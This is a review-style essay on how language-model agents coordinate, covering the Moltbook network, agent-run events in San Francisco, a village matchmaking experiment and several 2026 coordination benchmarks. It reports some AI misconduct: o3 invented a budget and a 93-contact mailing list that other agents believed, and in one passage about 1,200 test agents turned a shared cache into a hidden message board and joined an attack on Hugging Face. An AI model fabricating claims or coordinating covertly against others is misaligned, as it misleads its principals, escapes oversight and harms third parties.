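Experiments outside Moltbook suggest that memory affects how agents relate to one another. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents negotiated over scarce time, and their coalitions and reciprocity depended on memory that lasted beyond a single round. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) found that memories of particular partners changed whom agents consulted, but detected no gain in the accuracy of the agents' answers. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), agents with memory formed similar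 networks from run to run through free conversation. Letting agents talk therefore does not inevitably produce low reciprocity. A direct test on Moltbook would compare agents given a record of individuals with agents that lack one.

The site's design also favours broadcasting. Its checklist sent agents to a feed of new posts, and Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with few upvotes. Until March, the checklist didn't send agents back to their own threads, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented on their own threads. Votes gave agents little reason to write better comments. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) used a language model to rate comments by 5,000 active agents and found almost no correlation between an agent's average rating and its upvotes.

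Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's instructions with agents' behaviour before and after each change. Newcomers' first-day activity fell by 88% when new limits on them took effect. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. The same revision made replying to activity on their own posts agents' top priority, but agents took part in 13.1% of the threads on their own posts before the change and 12.7% in the four days after it. Either four days was too short to show an effect, or something besides the missing instruction had kept agents from replying.

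A third explanation is that owners direct their agents' behaviour. An agent set up to promote a cryptocurrency has little reason to build a friendship. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts and numbered names, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity also followed North American and European business hours, which suggests that owners started many of the sessions.

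Owners also abandon their agents, and an agent that has stopped running can't return comments, whatever it remembers. In *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first twelve days, the median agent was active for 2.48 minutes. Of the agents with at least five actions in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% had become inactive by the last two days.

Of the three explanations, the site's instructions have the most direct evidence, because agents' behaviour often changed soon after the instructions did. Human direction better explains the promotional posts and the rapid turnover. Memory of individuals would matter most for agents that stay long enough to meet again.

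### After the first weeks

Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook, as Fortune reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, shows no visible jump or drop in posts and comments around the purchase.

The decline had started earlier. De Marzo and colleagues report that weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. By early October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts and tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined daily. Spam bots had flooded fewer than 1% of posts, but those posts held about half of all the comments collected.

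With those posts removed, the longer discussions look less empty than the early reports suggested. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13.2% consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure was 85.6%, but they included threads with just one or two comments, which have little chance to branch. The deepest chain of replies in these longer discussions still typically had only three levels, and extra comments mostly made a discussion wider. These measurements don't show whether the same agents keep interacting with one another, so it remains unclear whether the agents that stayed have formed lasting relationships.

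## Agents that arrange events and meetings for real people

Two projects in California required agents to bring real people together, whereas Moltbook's agents could announce plans without anyone having to turn up. In one project, a team of agents organised public events in San Francisco. In the other, each resident of a temporary village had an agent that looked for people the resident might want to meet.

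### A story, a park and 23 guests

AI Village, AI Digest's long-running project, gives each agent its own computer with internet access and a place in a group chat that visitors can join. The agents write and organise their own memories. In spring 2025 they ran for two hours a day. After the agents had raised $2,000 for charity, the organisers let them choose their next goal. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents wanted to write an interactive story. The organisers hinted that this was slightly underwhelming, so the agents added a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people.

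The agents quickly divided up the work. GPT-4.1 wrote the story, Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned it into slides, Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures, and OpenAI's o3 looked for a venue. Claude Opus 4 joined later. People stepped in at several points.

| Task | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a venue | Sent eight emails in 26 days | The organisers told them to pick a park |
| Contacting a library | Tried to arrange a phone call, though they had no voices | A visitor offered to call, then pointed out that they could book online |
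| Registering guests | Sonnet made a form and advertised it on Twitter | Someone told Sonnet that the form didn't work |
| Finding a host | Sonnet and Opus each asked for volunteers | Larissa Schiavo answered Sonnet's tweet |
| Illustrating the story | Gemini made pictures but failed to get them into the slides | The organisers found them on its computer afterwards |

The venue search went worst. o3 had invented a budget, and Sonnet was already negotiating with one venue when it learned the price was $7,500. The agents then tried free venues, but the library they emailed didn't reply. On day 20 the organisers told them to stop looking for a venue and choose a park, and o3 picked Dolores Park.

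On 18 June, 23 people came, though AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* gives the number as about 25. Schiavo read out the slides, the audience voted on how the story should continue, and Opus corrected the text as they went along.

The agents did much of the organising, including the story, the publicity and the search for a host. But they couldn't secure a venue, which Isabella never had to do in Smallville. The event went ahead because the organisers replaced that task with an easier one.

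### The guest list that never existed

While the agents were inviting people, o3 made up a mailing list of 93 contacts and told the others about it. When o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

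AI Digest suspects that the other agents tended to believe o3 and write its claims into their memories. Memory kept the search going from one day to the next, as intended, but the search was based on a false claim. Meanwhile, the agents ignored a real picture that Gemini had emailed to all of them. The researchers would need to find out both whether a group of agents remembers information and why only some of it becomes part of the shared plan.

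Newer models have had similar trouble. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 spent hours removing a misconception from 18 files of the agents' shared handbook. The files described an obstacle to publishing web pages as ongoing, although 30 of the agents' 32 projects were already online. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed seven attempts to submit one correction. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* warns that other agents can pick up a hallucination, document it and build decisions on it, at which point correcting the agent that first made the claim no longer solves the problem.

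### A second event with newer models

In June 2026 AI Digest gave four newer agents, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, the goal of organising another event in San Francisco. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the day-by-day summary of what happened in AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, and the page carries a warning that the summary may contain mistakes.

The agents had a venue, a date and a registration page by the middle of the first afternoon, and held the event five days later. But they had much more help than the 2025 team. AI Digest assigned them Schiavo, an experienced organiser, who offered them a choice of two venues, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. The faster start is therefore weak evidence that the newer models were better at organising.

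The agents' checks on one another are better evidence of progress. Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number in the venue's address before it appeared on every flyer. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, went through the materials as "Sam", an imaginary shy guest who wouldn't ask for help. It found an outdated schedule and an activity that left guests stuck, and the team fixed both that day. Just before the doors opened, Opus 4.8 noticed spam on a web page that was about to go on display. Gemini 3.5 Flash had been looking after the page but was paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was working on a different goal, read about the spam in the chat history and removed it.

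The agents still duplicated work. When Schiavo asked for a one-page guide for two helpers, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both produced one. The summary lists several such cases that day.

The agents struggled most during the event itself. Consolidating memory helps an agent work for weeks, but it can also make the agent miss a cue. Opus 4.8 was consolidating its memory when Schiavo cued it to welcome the guests, and it took 69 seconds to answer. Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice and later attributed one of these failures to consolidating its memory during the programme.

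More than 70 people registered, but only 15 came, fewer than in 2025 despite the indoor venue and professional help. AI Digest's own newsletter helped bring in some of the registrations, so they were not all due to the agents.

Results on another repeated goal, raising money for charity, were no better. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), one agent's Effective Altruism Forum account, reported that a campaign that spring had raised $115 from three supporters so far, compared with the $2,000 the earlier agents had raised. The campaign was not yet over, and people may have been keener to donate when the project was new. Both goals depended on persuading strangers, so they are a poor measure of how much the models themselves had improved.

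### How the village matched its residents

Edge Esmeralda is a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where people interested in technology, science and art live together for up to four weeks. In June 2026 its organisers, Edge City, and the Cosmos Institute ran an experiment in which participants could have a personal agent. The institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents and 4,866 recorded messages to them, or about 20 messages per agent over the month.

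Most of the agents ran on Hermes, an open-source program with its own memory and scheduled tasks, and residents talked to them through the messaging app Telegram. Edge City's *What Can My Agent Do?* explains that the agents could look up the schedule, sign their owners up for events and send them a briefing every morning. At first residents mainly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was.

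A separate company, Index Network, built the matching system. The system started with what residents told their agents they wanted, from finding a collaborator to selling a spare bottle of milk. Index Network's *Discovery Protocol* describes the method. If Ruth wants help building a boat, a model first writes an imaginary description of a good match, perhaps a carpenter who has built dinghies. The software turns this description into an embedding, looks for real people with similar embeddings, and scores them on trust, timing, value and how well their aims fit with Ruth's.

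In Index Network's *@indexnetwork/protocol*, if Paul looks like a promising match for Ruth, her agent and his agent discuss whether the two should meet. The agents can propose, counter, accept, reject or ask a question. Ruth and Paul hear about the match only if both agents see a reason to continue, and a chat begins only if both people then say yes.

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
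|---|---|---|
| Wishes that residents told their agents | 505 | |
| Possible connections | 9,688 | About 19 per wish |
| Suggestions shown to residents | 572 | 5.9% |
| Suggestions that led to a chat | 147 | 25.7% |

The system rejected about 94% of possible connections before any person had to consider them. The agents held 11,593 discussions, more than the number of possible connections, so most of this filtering probably happened there. These discussions involved little bargaining, as about 82% ended within two exchanges, enough for a proposal and a reply. Among accepted connections, the median discussion took 4.9 seconds, while the median time from finding a match to both people accepting was 20 hours.

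It is also unclear how much the residents' own agents contributed. Index Network ran the discussions on its platform, which can pass each turn to a person's own agent, but the organisers don't say how often it did so in the village. If the platform usually answered from a stored profile, much of what Ruth's agent had learned about her during the month may have had no effect on the discussions.

The organisers also didn't compare the system with a simpler one. A quarter of the suggestions led to a chat, but the village's residents were eager to meet people and might have accepted almost as many suggestions from a plain search of the directory. Showing some residents matches from the search alone would test whether the agents' discussions improved the matches. Index Network reports that 67% of the connections it sought crossed backgrounds or social circles, but the company classified the connections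 itself.

The organisers counted a suggestion as accepted once the two people started chatting. The 147 accepted suggestions are therefore not a count of meetings, although they are sometimes described that way, for example in the summary at the top of Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some people certainly met, and one organiser overheard a resident say, "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you." One of the organisers' questions for their next experiment is whether such introductions lead to useful relationships.

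Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones. The later report doesn't compare the two groups. Even if it showed a difference, that might be because sociable people used their agents more.

### A trip to the coast and a shared budget

The village's closest parallel to the Valentine's Day party was a trip to the coast. One resident told their agent they would love to organise one, which meant arranging shared cars for the hour's drive. The agent passed the idea to other people's agents in private chats. Someone who had heard about the plan from their own agent then posted about it in the village's Telegram group and set up a group for the trip.

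The agents spread the news, much as Smallville's agents did, but a person turned it into a joint activity. Spreading the news was still useful, because the resident's wish might otherwise have gone no further. The organisers don't say how many people went or who arranged the cars, so we can learn little from the story about whether agents could have handled the harder part, organising the activity.

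The agents' spending decisions had more direct consequences. Residents used a system called Simocracy to create 82 AI representatives, or "Sims", each with its own values and speaking style. The Sims judged 35 proposals over ten rounds, with $1,000 distributed in each round. In each round, every participating Sim separately estimated how much value different amounts of money would add to each proposal. An optimisation program then combined the estimates into a budget. The money went to projects including a sauna, a medical-imaging study and a hat made from recycled fishing nets.

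Because each Sim made its estimates independently, the optimisation program did most of the coordination. The residents didn't approve the final allocation before it was recorded. One resident said their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", while another corrected one of their Sim's votes. These two comments are too few to show how faithfully the 82 Sims represented their owners.

### Invented profiles and confusing names

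An agent that negotiates for someone needs accurate information about them. One early tester praised the setup but said the agent had "hallucinated an interesting summary about me". Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), the slides for new users, had warned that an agent might research someone else with the same name. In the second week, the organisers encouraged residents to ask their usual chatbot to summarise what it knew about them, then edit the summary and give it to their village agent.

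An error in someone's profile could lead to bad matches or missed ones, even when the rest of the system works. If Paul's profile wrongly lists him as a boat builder, both agents may find good reasons for him to meet Ruth. The agents had to ask their owners before making introductions, so Paul could correct the error when he saw the suggestion. But this safeguard covered only matches the agents had accepted, so it would not help if the error led Paul's agent to reject a good match.

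One resident also built a forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution". Unlike most agents on Moltbook, these agents had owners who lived near one another and could discuss proposals in person. Huxiu reports that on 13 June "FollowtheFlowers" and "Agent Plaza 03" appeared as separate agents in the same discussion, but both replies came from one account. The number of names in a debate is therefore not a reliable count of the agents in it.

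According to the same report, another agent, PoolParty, suggested on 18 June that they package the forum's discussions and earn money by distributing them. Others objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a content business, and the argument lasted several rounds. Isabella met less disagreement in Smallville. But the posts alone don't show whether the objections came from the agents or from their owners' instructions. The organisers also don't report that the constitution changed any agent's behaviour.

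### What real guests add

The agents at the Smallville party may have attended because language models tend to be agreeable. That can't explain why real people travel to a park for an event run by agents, but they may come because they follow AI Village or are curious about such an event. Comparing turnout with that of an ordinary event with the same programme and publicity, but no mention of AI, would show how much the novelty mattered.

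People also have commitments that an agent can't see, whereas in Smallville the same software stored every guest's plan for the day. After one talk at Edge Esmeralda, four or five people asked to meet the researcher Ivan Vendrov, who found that arranging the meetings became a burden in itself. Each agent may serve its owner well by proposing another promising meeting, but together the agents can fill everyone's week. The agents at Edge Esmeralda also used up the village's shared credits for running models, a small real-life case of the shared-resource problem that GovSim simulates with a lake.

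Smallville's original code supplied a default when an agent gave an invalid answer, but a real setting has no such fallback when something goes wrong. On the day of the San Francisco team's 2026 event, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 following a US government export-control directive, and the remaining agents divided up the final jobs. People made most of the other repairs by offering to make calls, reporting a broken form or calling on Kimi again when it fell silent. Judging the agents by the number of guests therefore credits them with this help.

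Agents' claims about a real event can be checked if someone is there to look. At the 2026 event, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera. One agent called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third a blank white rectangle.

At an event in Dolores Park in 2025, Opus tried to order cheese pizza for the guests. Three cheese pizzas arrived a few minutes later, but they were leftovers from an unrelated running group nearby. Someone reading the agents' log could mistake this for a successful order.

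## Controlled tests of coordination with partners

Attendance at the San Francisco events was only an indirect measure of how well the agents worked together. Three studies from 2026 measure coordination directly, using agents that differ in what they know about their partners. Some talk to teammates throughout a long game, some meet a stranger with no chance to agree on a plan, and some get no hint that anyone else is there.

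### Scoring teamwork apart from progress

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which a warrior, a forager and a miner explore nine levels, craft tools and fight monsters for up to 10,000 turns. Each turn, an agent receives a text description of its surroundings and a record of its last eight turns. It chooses one action, and can also send its teammates a short message and write private notes in a scratchpad.

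In each game, the software turns a different selection of trees, ores, monsters and building sites into coordination tasks. In a synchronous task, two or three agents must stand on different sides of a target, face it and act in the same turn. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a set number of turns, three to six on the hardest setting. Agents can attempt work outside their role, but on that setting these attempts succeed 10% of the time.

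A team earns points the first time any member reaches one of 93 achievements. The ordinary achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, are worth 217 points in total. The 27 coordination achievements, such as mining a diamond together, are worth 159. Tessera and colleagues calculate a separate percentage for each group:

base score = 100 × base points / 217

coordination score = 100 × coordination points / 159

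The table gives selected results on the hardest setting, where all three agents in a team ran on the same model.

| Team | Base score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| Programs trained on the game | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7 | 8.3 |
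| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Average of all 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 |

The trained programs had practised for a billion steps, so Gemini 3.1 Pro did well to match them without any practice. The researchers' own score comes from a single session of only 455 turns, so people can probably do better.

GPT-5.4 had the second-best base score of the language models, but several much smaller models beat it on coordination. This is possible because a team gets full credit for an ordinary achievement whichever agent reaches it, so three capable agents can collect wood, make a pickaxe and mine iron while ignoring one another. A synchronous task requires all its participants to act in the same turn, and an agent that acts one turn early achieves nothing. If each of three agents independently has an 80% chance of being in the right place and acting in the right turn, the chance that all three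 do so is 0.8³, or about 51%.

GPT-5.4's agents did cooperate in less demanding ways. They made more trades than any other team, averaging 48.9 compared with 29.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But trading requires little coordination in timing, because an agent can hand over wood at any distance and up to ten turns after a teammate asks for it. On tasks that fail unless everyone acts together, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18% of the available reward and no other language model earned more than 9%.

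Having partners can also slow ordinary progress. Gemma 4 31B had a base score of 12.8 when it played alone in the same world, compared with 7.3 in the full team game.

### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the system from two models, again on the hardest setting. They couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so they reduced it to the lowest level available.

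| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro: coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro: base | Gemma 4 31B: coordination | Gemma 4 31B: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reduced or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

These agents played whole games with a part removed, whereas the reduced Smallville agents only answered interview questions. The table is therefore direct evidence of which parts help a group act together, at least in this game.

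Removing messages lowered coordination scores the most. Gemini lost about 70% of its coordination score and Gemma 57%, while their base scores changed much less. Some models in GovSim preserved the lake without talking, but an agent in ALEM cannot work out alone which turn its teammates will act in. In a sample of messages classified by a language model, 35.7% of Gemini's dealt with timing, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's.

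The scratchpad improved Gemini's coordination but made almost no difference to Gemma's, probably because the two models used it differently. About 69% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with about 33% of Gemma's. In one note, Gemini's warrior planned to complete a handover in turn 9, move west in turn 10 and give wood to a teammate in turn 11, because the teammate would have asked for it by then. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and surroundings, which the next prompt often repeated.

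This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. Making Gemini write notes without plans would be a better test. The drop in Gemini's score is also less certain than the drop without messages. Gemini played only ten games in this setting, and the 95% confidence interval for its full-system score runs from 13.5 to 21.5.

The scratchpad combines an external memory with a planning module, and both models used it mainly for the present and the near future. Fewer than one note in ten contained words about the past, such as "tried" or "failed". Agents without a scratchpad still had the last eight turns in their prompts. The result therefore shows more about written plans than about long-term memory. ALEM can't show whether reflection helps, because its agents have no reflection step.

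Reasoning was the only part whose removal lowered both scores for both models. Reasoning also affected the other parts. With less of it, Gemini's notes shrank from an average of 207 characters to 69, and its messages from 132 to 53. Some of the drop in scores may therefore have come from poorer plans and messages.

### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams. All six scored lower on coordination than the average of the same models in uniform teams, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points. Their base scores were 1.1 points higher on average.

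The division of roles also mattered. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the warrior, and 8.6 when the researchers rotated the roles and made it the miner. The corresponding average for uniform teams was 11.9. Six teams are too few for a general estimate, but agents on different models may differ in how they phrase requests or how far ahead they plan. The ALEM agents could at least use messages to sort out such differences.

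### Meeting a partner without practice

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) removed that opportunity. Zero-shot coordination means working with an independently developed partner without practising together or agreeing on a plan for the task beforehand. Developers may agree in advance on general principles, but on nothing specific to the game. Two self-driving cars from different companies face this problem when they meet at a narrow gap. Either car can go first, but if both wait, neither gets through.

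Copies of a model may share the same arbitrary habits, so the researchers also measure cross-play, in which agents from different sources play together. For agents i and j, they average over both ways of assigning the roles:

J(i, j) = ½ [R(i, j) + R(j, i)]

R is the average joint reward when the agent named first takes the first role.

Their simplest game is Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also lose 5 points to remove the wall and let Bob see the animal, or gain 1 point by ending the game. Bob then gains 10 points for a right guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, or gains half a point if he declines to guess. The two share all rewards.

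If they had agreed that a lit bulb means "cat", they would score 10 every time. The opposite code would work just as well, and they have no way to choose between them. Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. If Bob always guesses, using the light earns on average

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the light is the better choice only if q is above 0.75. If the partner is equally likely to use either code, q is 0.5 and the light earns 0 points on average.

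The prompts instructed the agents to choose actions that would work with independent partners, yet many agents used the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that neither code was inherently preferable but still chose "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to be the natural signal for a dog. Even when paired with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, almost always removed the wall, whereas the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its low reasoning setting but removed it 74% of the time at its high setting. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at the high setting, while the older GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time.

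### Red arrows, colours and the alphabet

The wording of a game's description also affected the agents' choices, even when the rewards stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B removed it less often. Translating the description into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game for 1 point.

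When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 almost stopped removing the wall (about 5% of cases) and turned on the light whichever animal it saw. This information should have helped if a model consistently picked the same code as the natural one.

In another game, two players try to choose the same lever. One lever offers the highest reward, 1.01, and another is marked with a "big red arrow". Either is a reasonable choice if the partner picks it too. The researchers used code agents, which write a program for both roles before the game starts, whereas text agents choose each move when prompted. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the lever worth 1.01, while Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs. Because each model was consistent, testing it only with copies of itself would not have revealed that the two models choose different levers.

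Labels can also help agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In a small card game that Hayler and colleagues adapted, the first player can use action A or C to tell the second which card it holds. The two possible codes work equally well, and a safe alternative guarantees 8 points. Most programs matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, following alphabetical order. In cross-play between models, they averaged 9.53 out of 10 points.

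In the original version of the same game, the rewards make the reverse code the only perfect one. Some programs found this code and others followed the alphabet, so the cross-play average fell to 6.48. The same programs averaged 9.48 when each played both roles. Alphabetical order can also fail to coordinate partners who read the rules in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

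### A shared text about coordination

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition (CFD), a short text of general principles that independent developers agree to give their agents. Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To do this, the agent checks whether a different but equivalent signal would have worked just as well, and whether it could swap roles with its partner. Using the light in Cat & Dog fails the first check, so Alice should remove the wall.

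The table shows average rewards in several tests.

| Test | Without CFD | With CFD |
|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog, text agents on four models in all 16 pairings | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Cat & Dog, code agents on different models | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Card game with two equally good codes, code agents on different models | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Ten rounds of a signalling game, Grok 4.1 Fast with a copy | 95.8 | 50.0 |

In Cat & Dog, all 16 pairings of text agents scored exactly 5 with the CFD, although each pairing played only five games. Showing agents examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable than the CFD. The CFD also led code agents to consistently choose the lever worth 1.01.

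The last two rows show the CFD's drawback. In the ten-round game, players learn the right answer after each round, so they can work out each other's code and then use it to earn 10 points a round. With the CFD, Grok's agents instead gave up points to reveal the answer every time and earned 5. In the card game, the CFD discouraged programs from using the alphabetical code that had worked well for them. Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution preferable to disastrous misunderstandings, but acknowledge that avoiding both remains an open problem. The CFD reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games tested with text agents for Grok 4.1 Fast, and in five for GPT-5.2.

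The researchers also had a program repeatedly change the text and keep the versions that improved scores. The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written one and begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It worked better than the hand-written text for Grok's text agents and modestly improved cross-play between other models. Neither text improved scores in a reduced version of Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give one another hints about them.

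### A partner nobody mentioned

The agents in ALEM and Cat & Dog know that they have partners. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompts don't mention partners. In each run, they gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and divided one of the tasks between two agents.

In one run with four agents, two had to report the same product, C_A times C_B. The first agent had to calculate C_B by adding up the digits of 861298, and its partner had to calculate C_A from the digits of 659838. Neither had the other's number. The other two agents had separate tasks that they could solve alone.

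All four agents also shared a store, though the prompt described it as attached to "this workspace" and said it saved agents from repeating intermediate work. Each agent could list the names of saved entries, read an entry or write one. The entries didn't show who had written them.

GPT-6 Astra solved this run in six steps. Both partners listed the store's contents and found it empty. They saved their results, 34 and 39, as C_B and C_A. When they listed the contents again, each saw an entry with the name it needed and read it. After listing the contents once more, both submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326.

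A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without access to the original code. In the table, "read" counts runs in which any agent read another agent's entry, and "solved" counts runs in which both partners gave the right answer. The researchers excluded some runs from the totals, mostly because of unreadable replies.

| Model | Original: read | Original: solved | Rebuilt: read | Rebuilt: solved |
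|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | too few valid runs | too few valid runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
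| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The low-scoring models failed mostly because they didn't save results for their partners to find. In the original experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash's partners never saved a result, and Claude Sonnet 5's did so in only 9 of 50 runs. Across both versions of the experiment, there were 501 runs in which a listing showed an agent someone else's entry, and in 493 of them the agent then read it. When the researchers put both partners' results into the store in advance for four models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, each model solved at least 48 of 50 runs in the original laboratory.

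To check that the agents were passing answers through the store, the researchers gave each GPT-6 Astra agent a private store and left the prompt unchanged. Solved runs fell from 49 to 0 in one laboratory and from 47 to 0 in the other.

### The effect of one ordinary sentence

The prompt also told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting", advice a developer might give any agent. Without this instruction, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries fell from 50 to 1 in both laboratories.

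All the partners looked in the store at the start, when it was still empty. With the sentence in the prompt, 99 of 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in the original laboratory looked again after their partner had saved something, but none did without it. An instruction to consult memory only at the start, like the one that Anthropic's memory tool adds, would probably not have been enough. The sentence also led GPT-6 Astra's partners to save results more often, in all 50 runs with it but in only 28 and 23 runs without it.

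In the original laboratory, removing the sentence reduced the number of GPT-5.4 mini runs with reads from 33 to 11. Removing it made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5, whose agents seldom saved anything that could be found later.

### A parser fault and colliding names

The second researcher also ran a version with reworded tasks and instructions. Coordination fell for most models, which might suggest that it depended on the original wording. GPT-6 Astra still read across agents in 41 of 50 runs but solved the task in only 13. The results for two other models have more mundane explanations.

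Claude Haiku 4.5 had no valid runs because the software that interpreted the agents' replies accepted only a bare command, and Haiku often wrote a sentence before the command. The software rejected 309 of Haiku's replies for this reason, and the more tolerant method in the original experiment would have accepted 308 of them. The lack of valid runs is therefore not evidence about Haiku's ability to coordinate.

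GPT-5 nano's count fell to 17 of 50 runs, and even that was too high because it included accidental reads of other agents' entries. The new instructions let agents name their own entries, and several chose generic names such as "calc" and "temp". Agents overwrote one another's entries, then got someone else's number when they tried to retrieve their own. Only two of the 17 runs remain if reads of names the reader had already used are excluded. The agents didn't solve the task in any of the 50 runs.

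The OpenAI models also ran with less reasoning in this version than in the original, so Abrahamsson and colleagues can't say how much of the decline came from the wording.

### Why using a partner's result doesn't show intention

The private-store test shows that the shared entries made success possible, but not that agents wrote them for a partner. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their results in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. Without the sentence about checking again, the counts were 28 and 23 with a shared store and 27 and 20 with a private one. Agents couldn't tell the two kinds of store apart, so similar rates are to be expected if they were keeping notes for themselves.

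The partners' written reasoning gives little sign of cooperation either. Of the 381 partners that read another agent's entry in the original experiment, 21 mentioned another worker or process, and none of those ran on GPT-6 Astra. Most of the mentions came before the agent had seen another agent's entry. The task named C_A and C_B, so an agent could look up the missing value by name.

The arithmetic experiment does not show agents leaving messages for one another, but agents elsewhere have used a shared store that way. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environments turned a shared software cache into a message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

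### How the test changes the ranking

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coordination score of the language models in ALEM, but it never read a partner's entry in the shared store. GPT-5.4 coordinated poorly in ALEM but read other agents' entries in every run of the original store experiment. Both models used high reasoning settings in ALEM and low ones in the store experiment, which may partly explain the reversal.

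Another likely reason is that notes served different purposes in the two experiments. ALEM's prompt describes the scratchpad as the agent's only memory, so writing down a plan is useful. In the store experiment, every prompt already contains all of the agent's own earlier steps, so an agent gains almost nothing by saving its result. Skipping the note is efficient when a model works alone, but it leaves a partner stuck without the result.

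ALEM scores also depend heavily on what the prompt includes. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.7 on coordination with a full guide to the ordinary game, but 8.8 when Tessera and colleagues added the rules for joint tasks, along with cues such as how many agents a target needed. Its base score fell from 10.1 to 7.3, perhaps because agents spent turns on joint tasks instead of ordinary ones.

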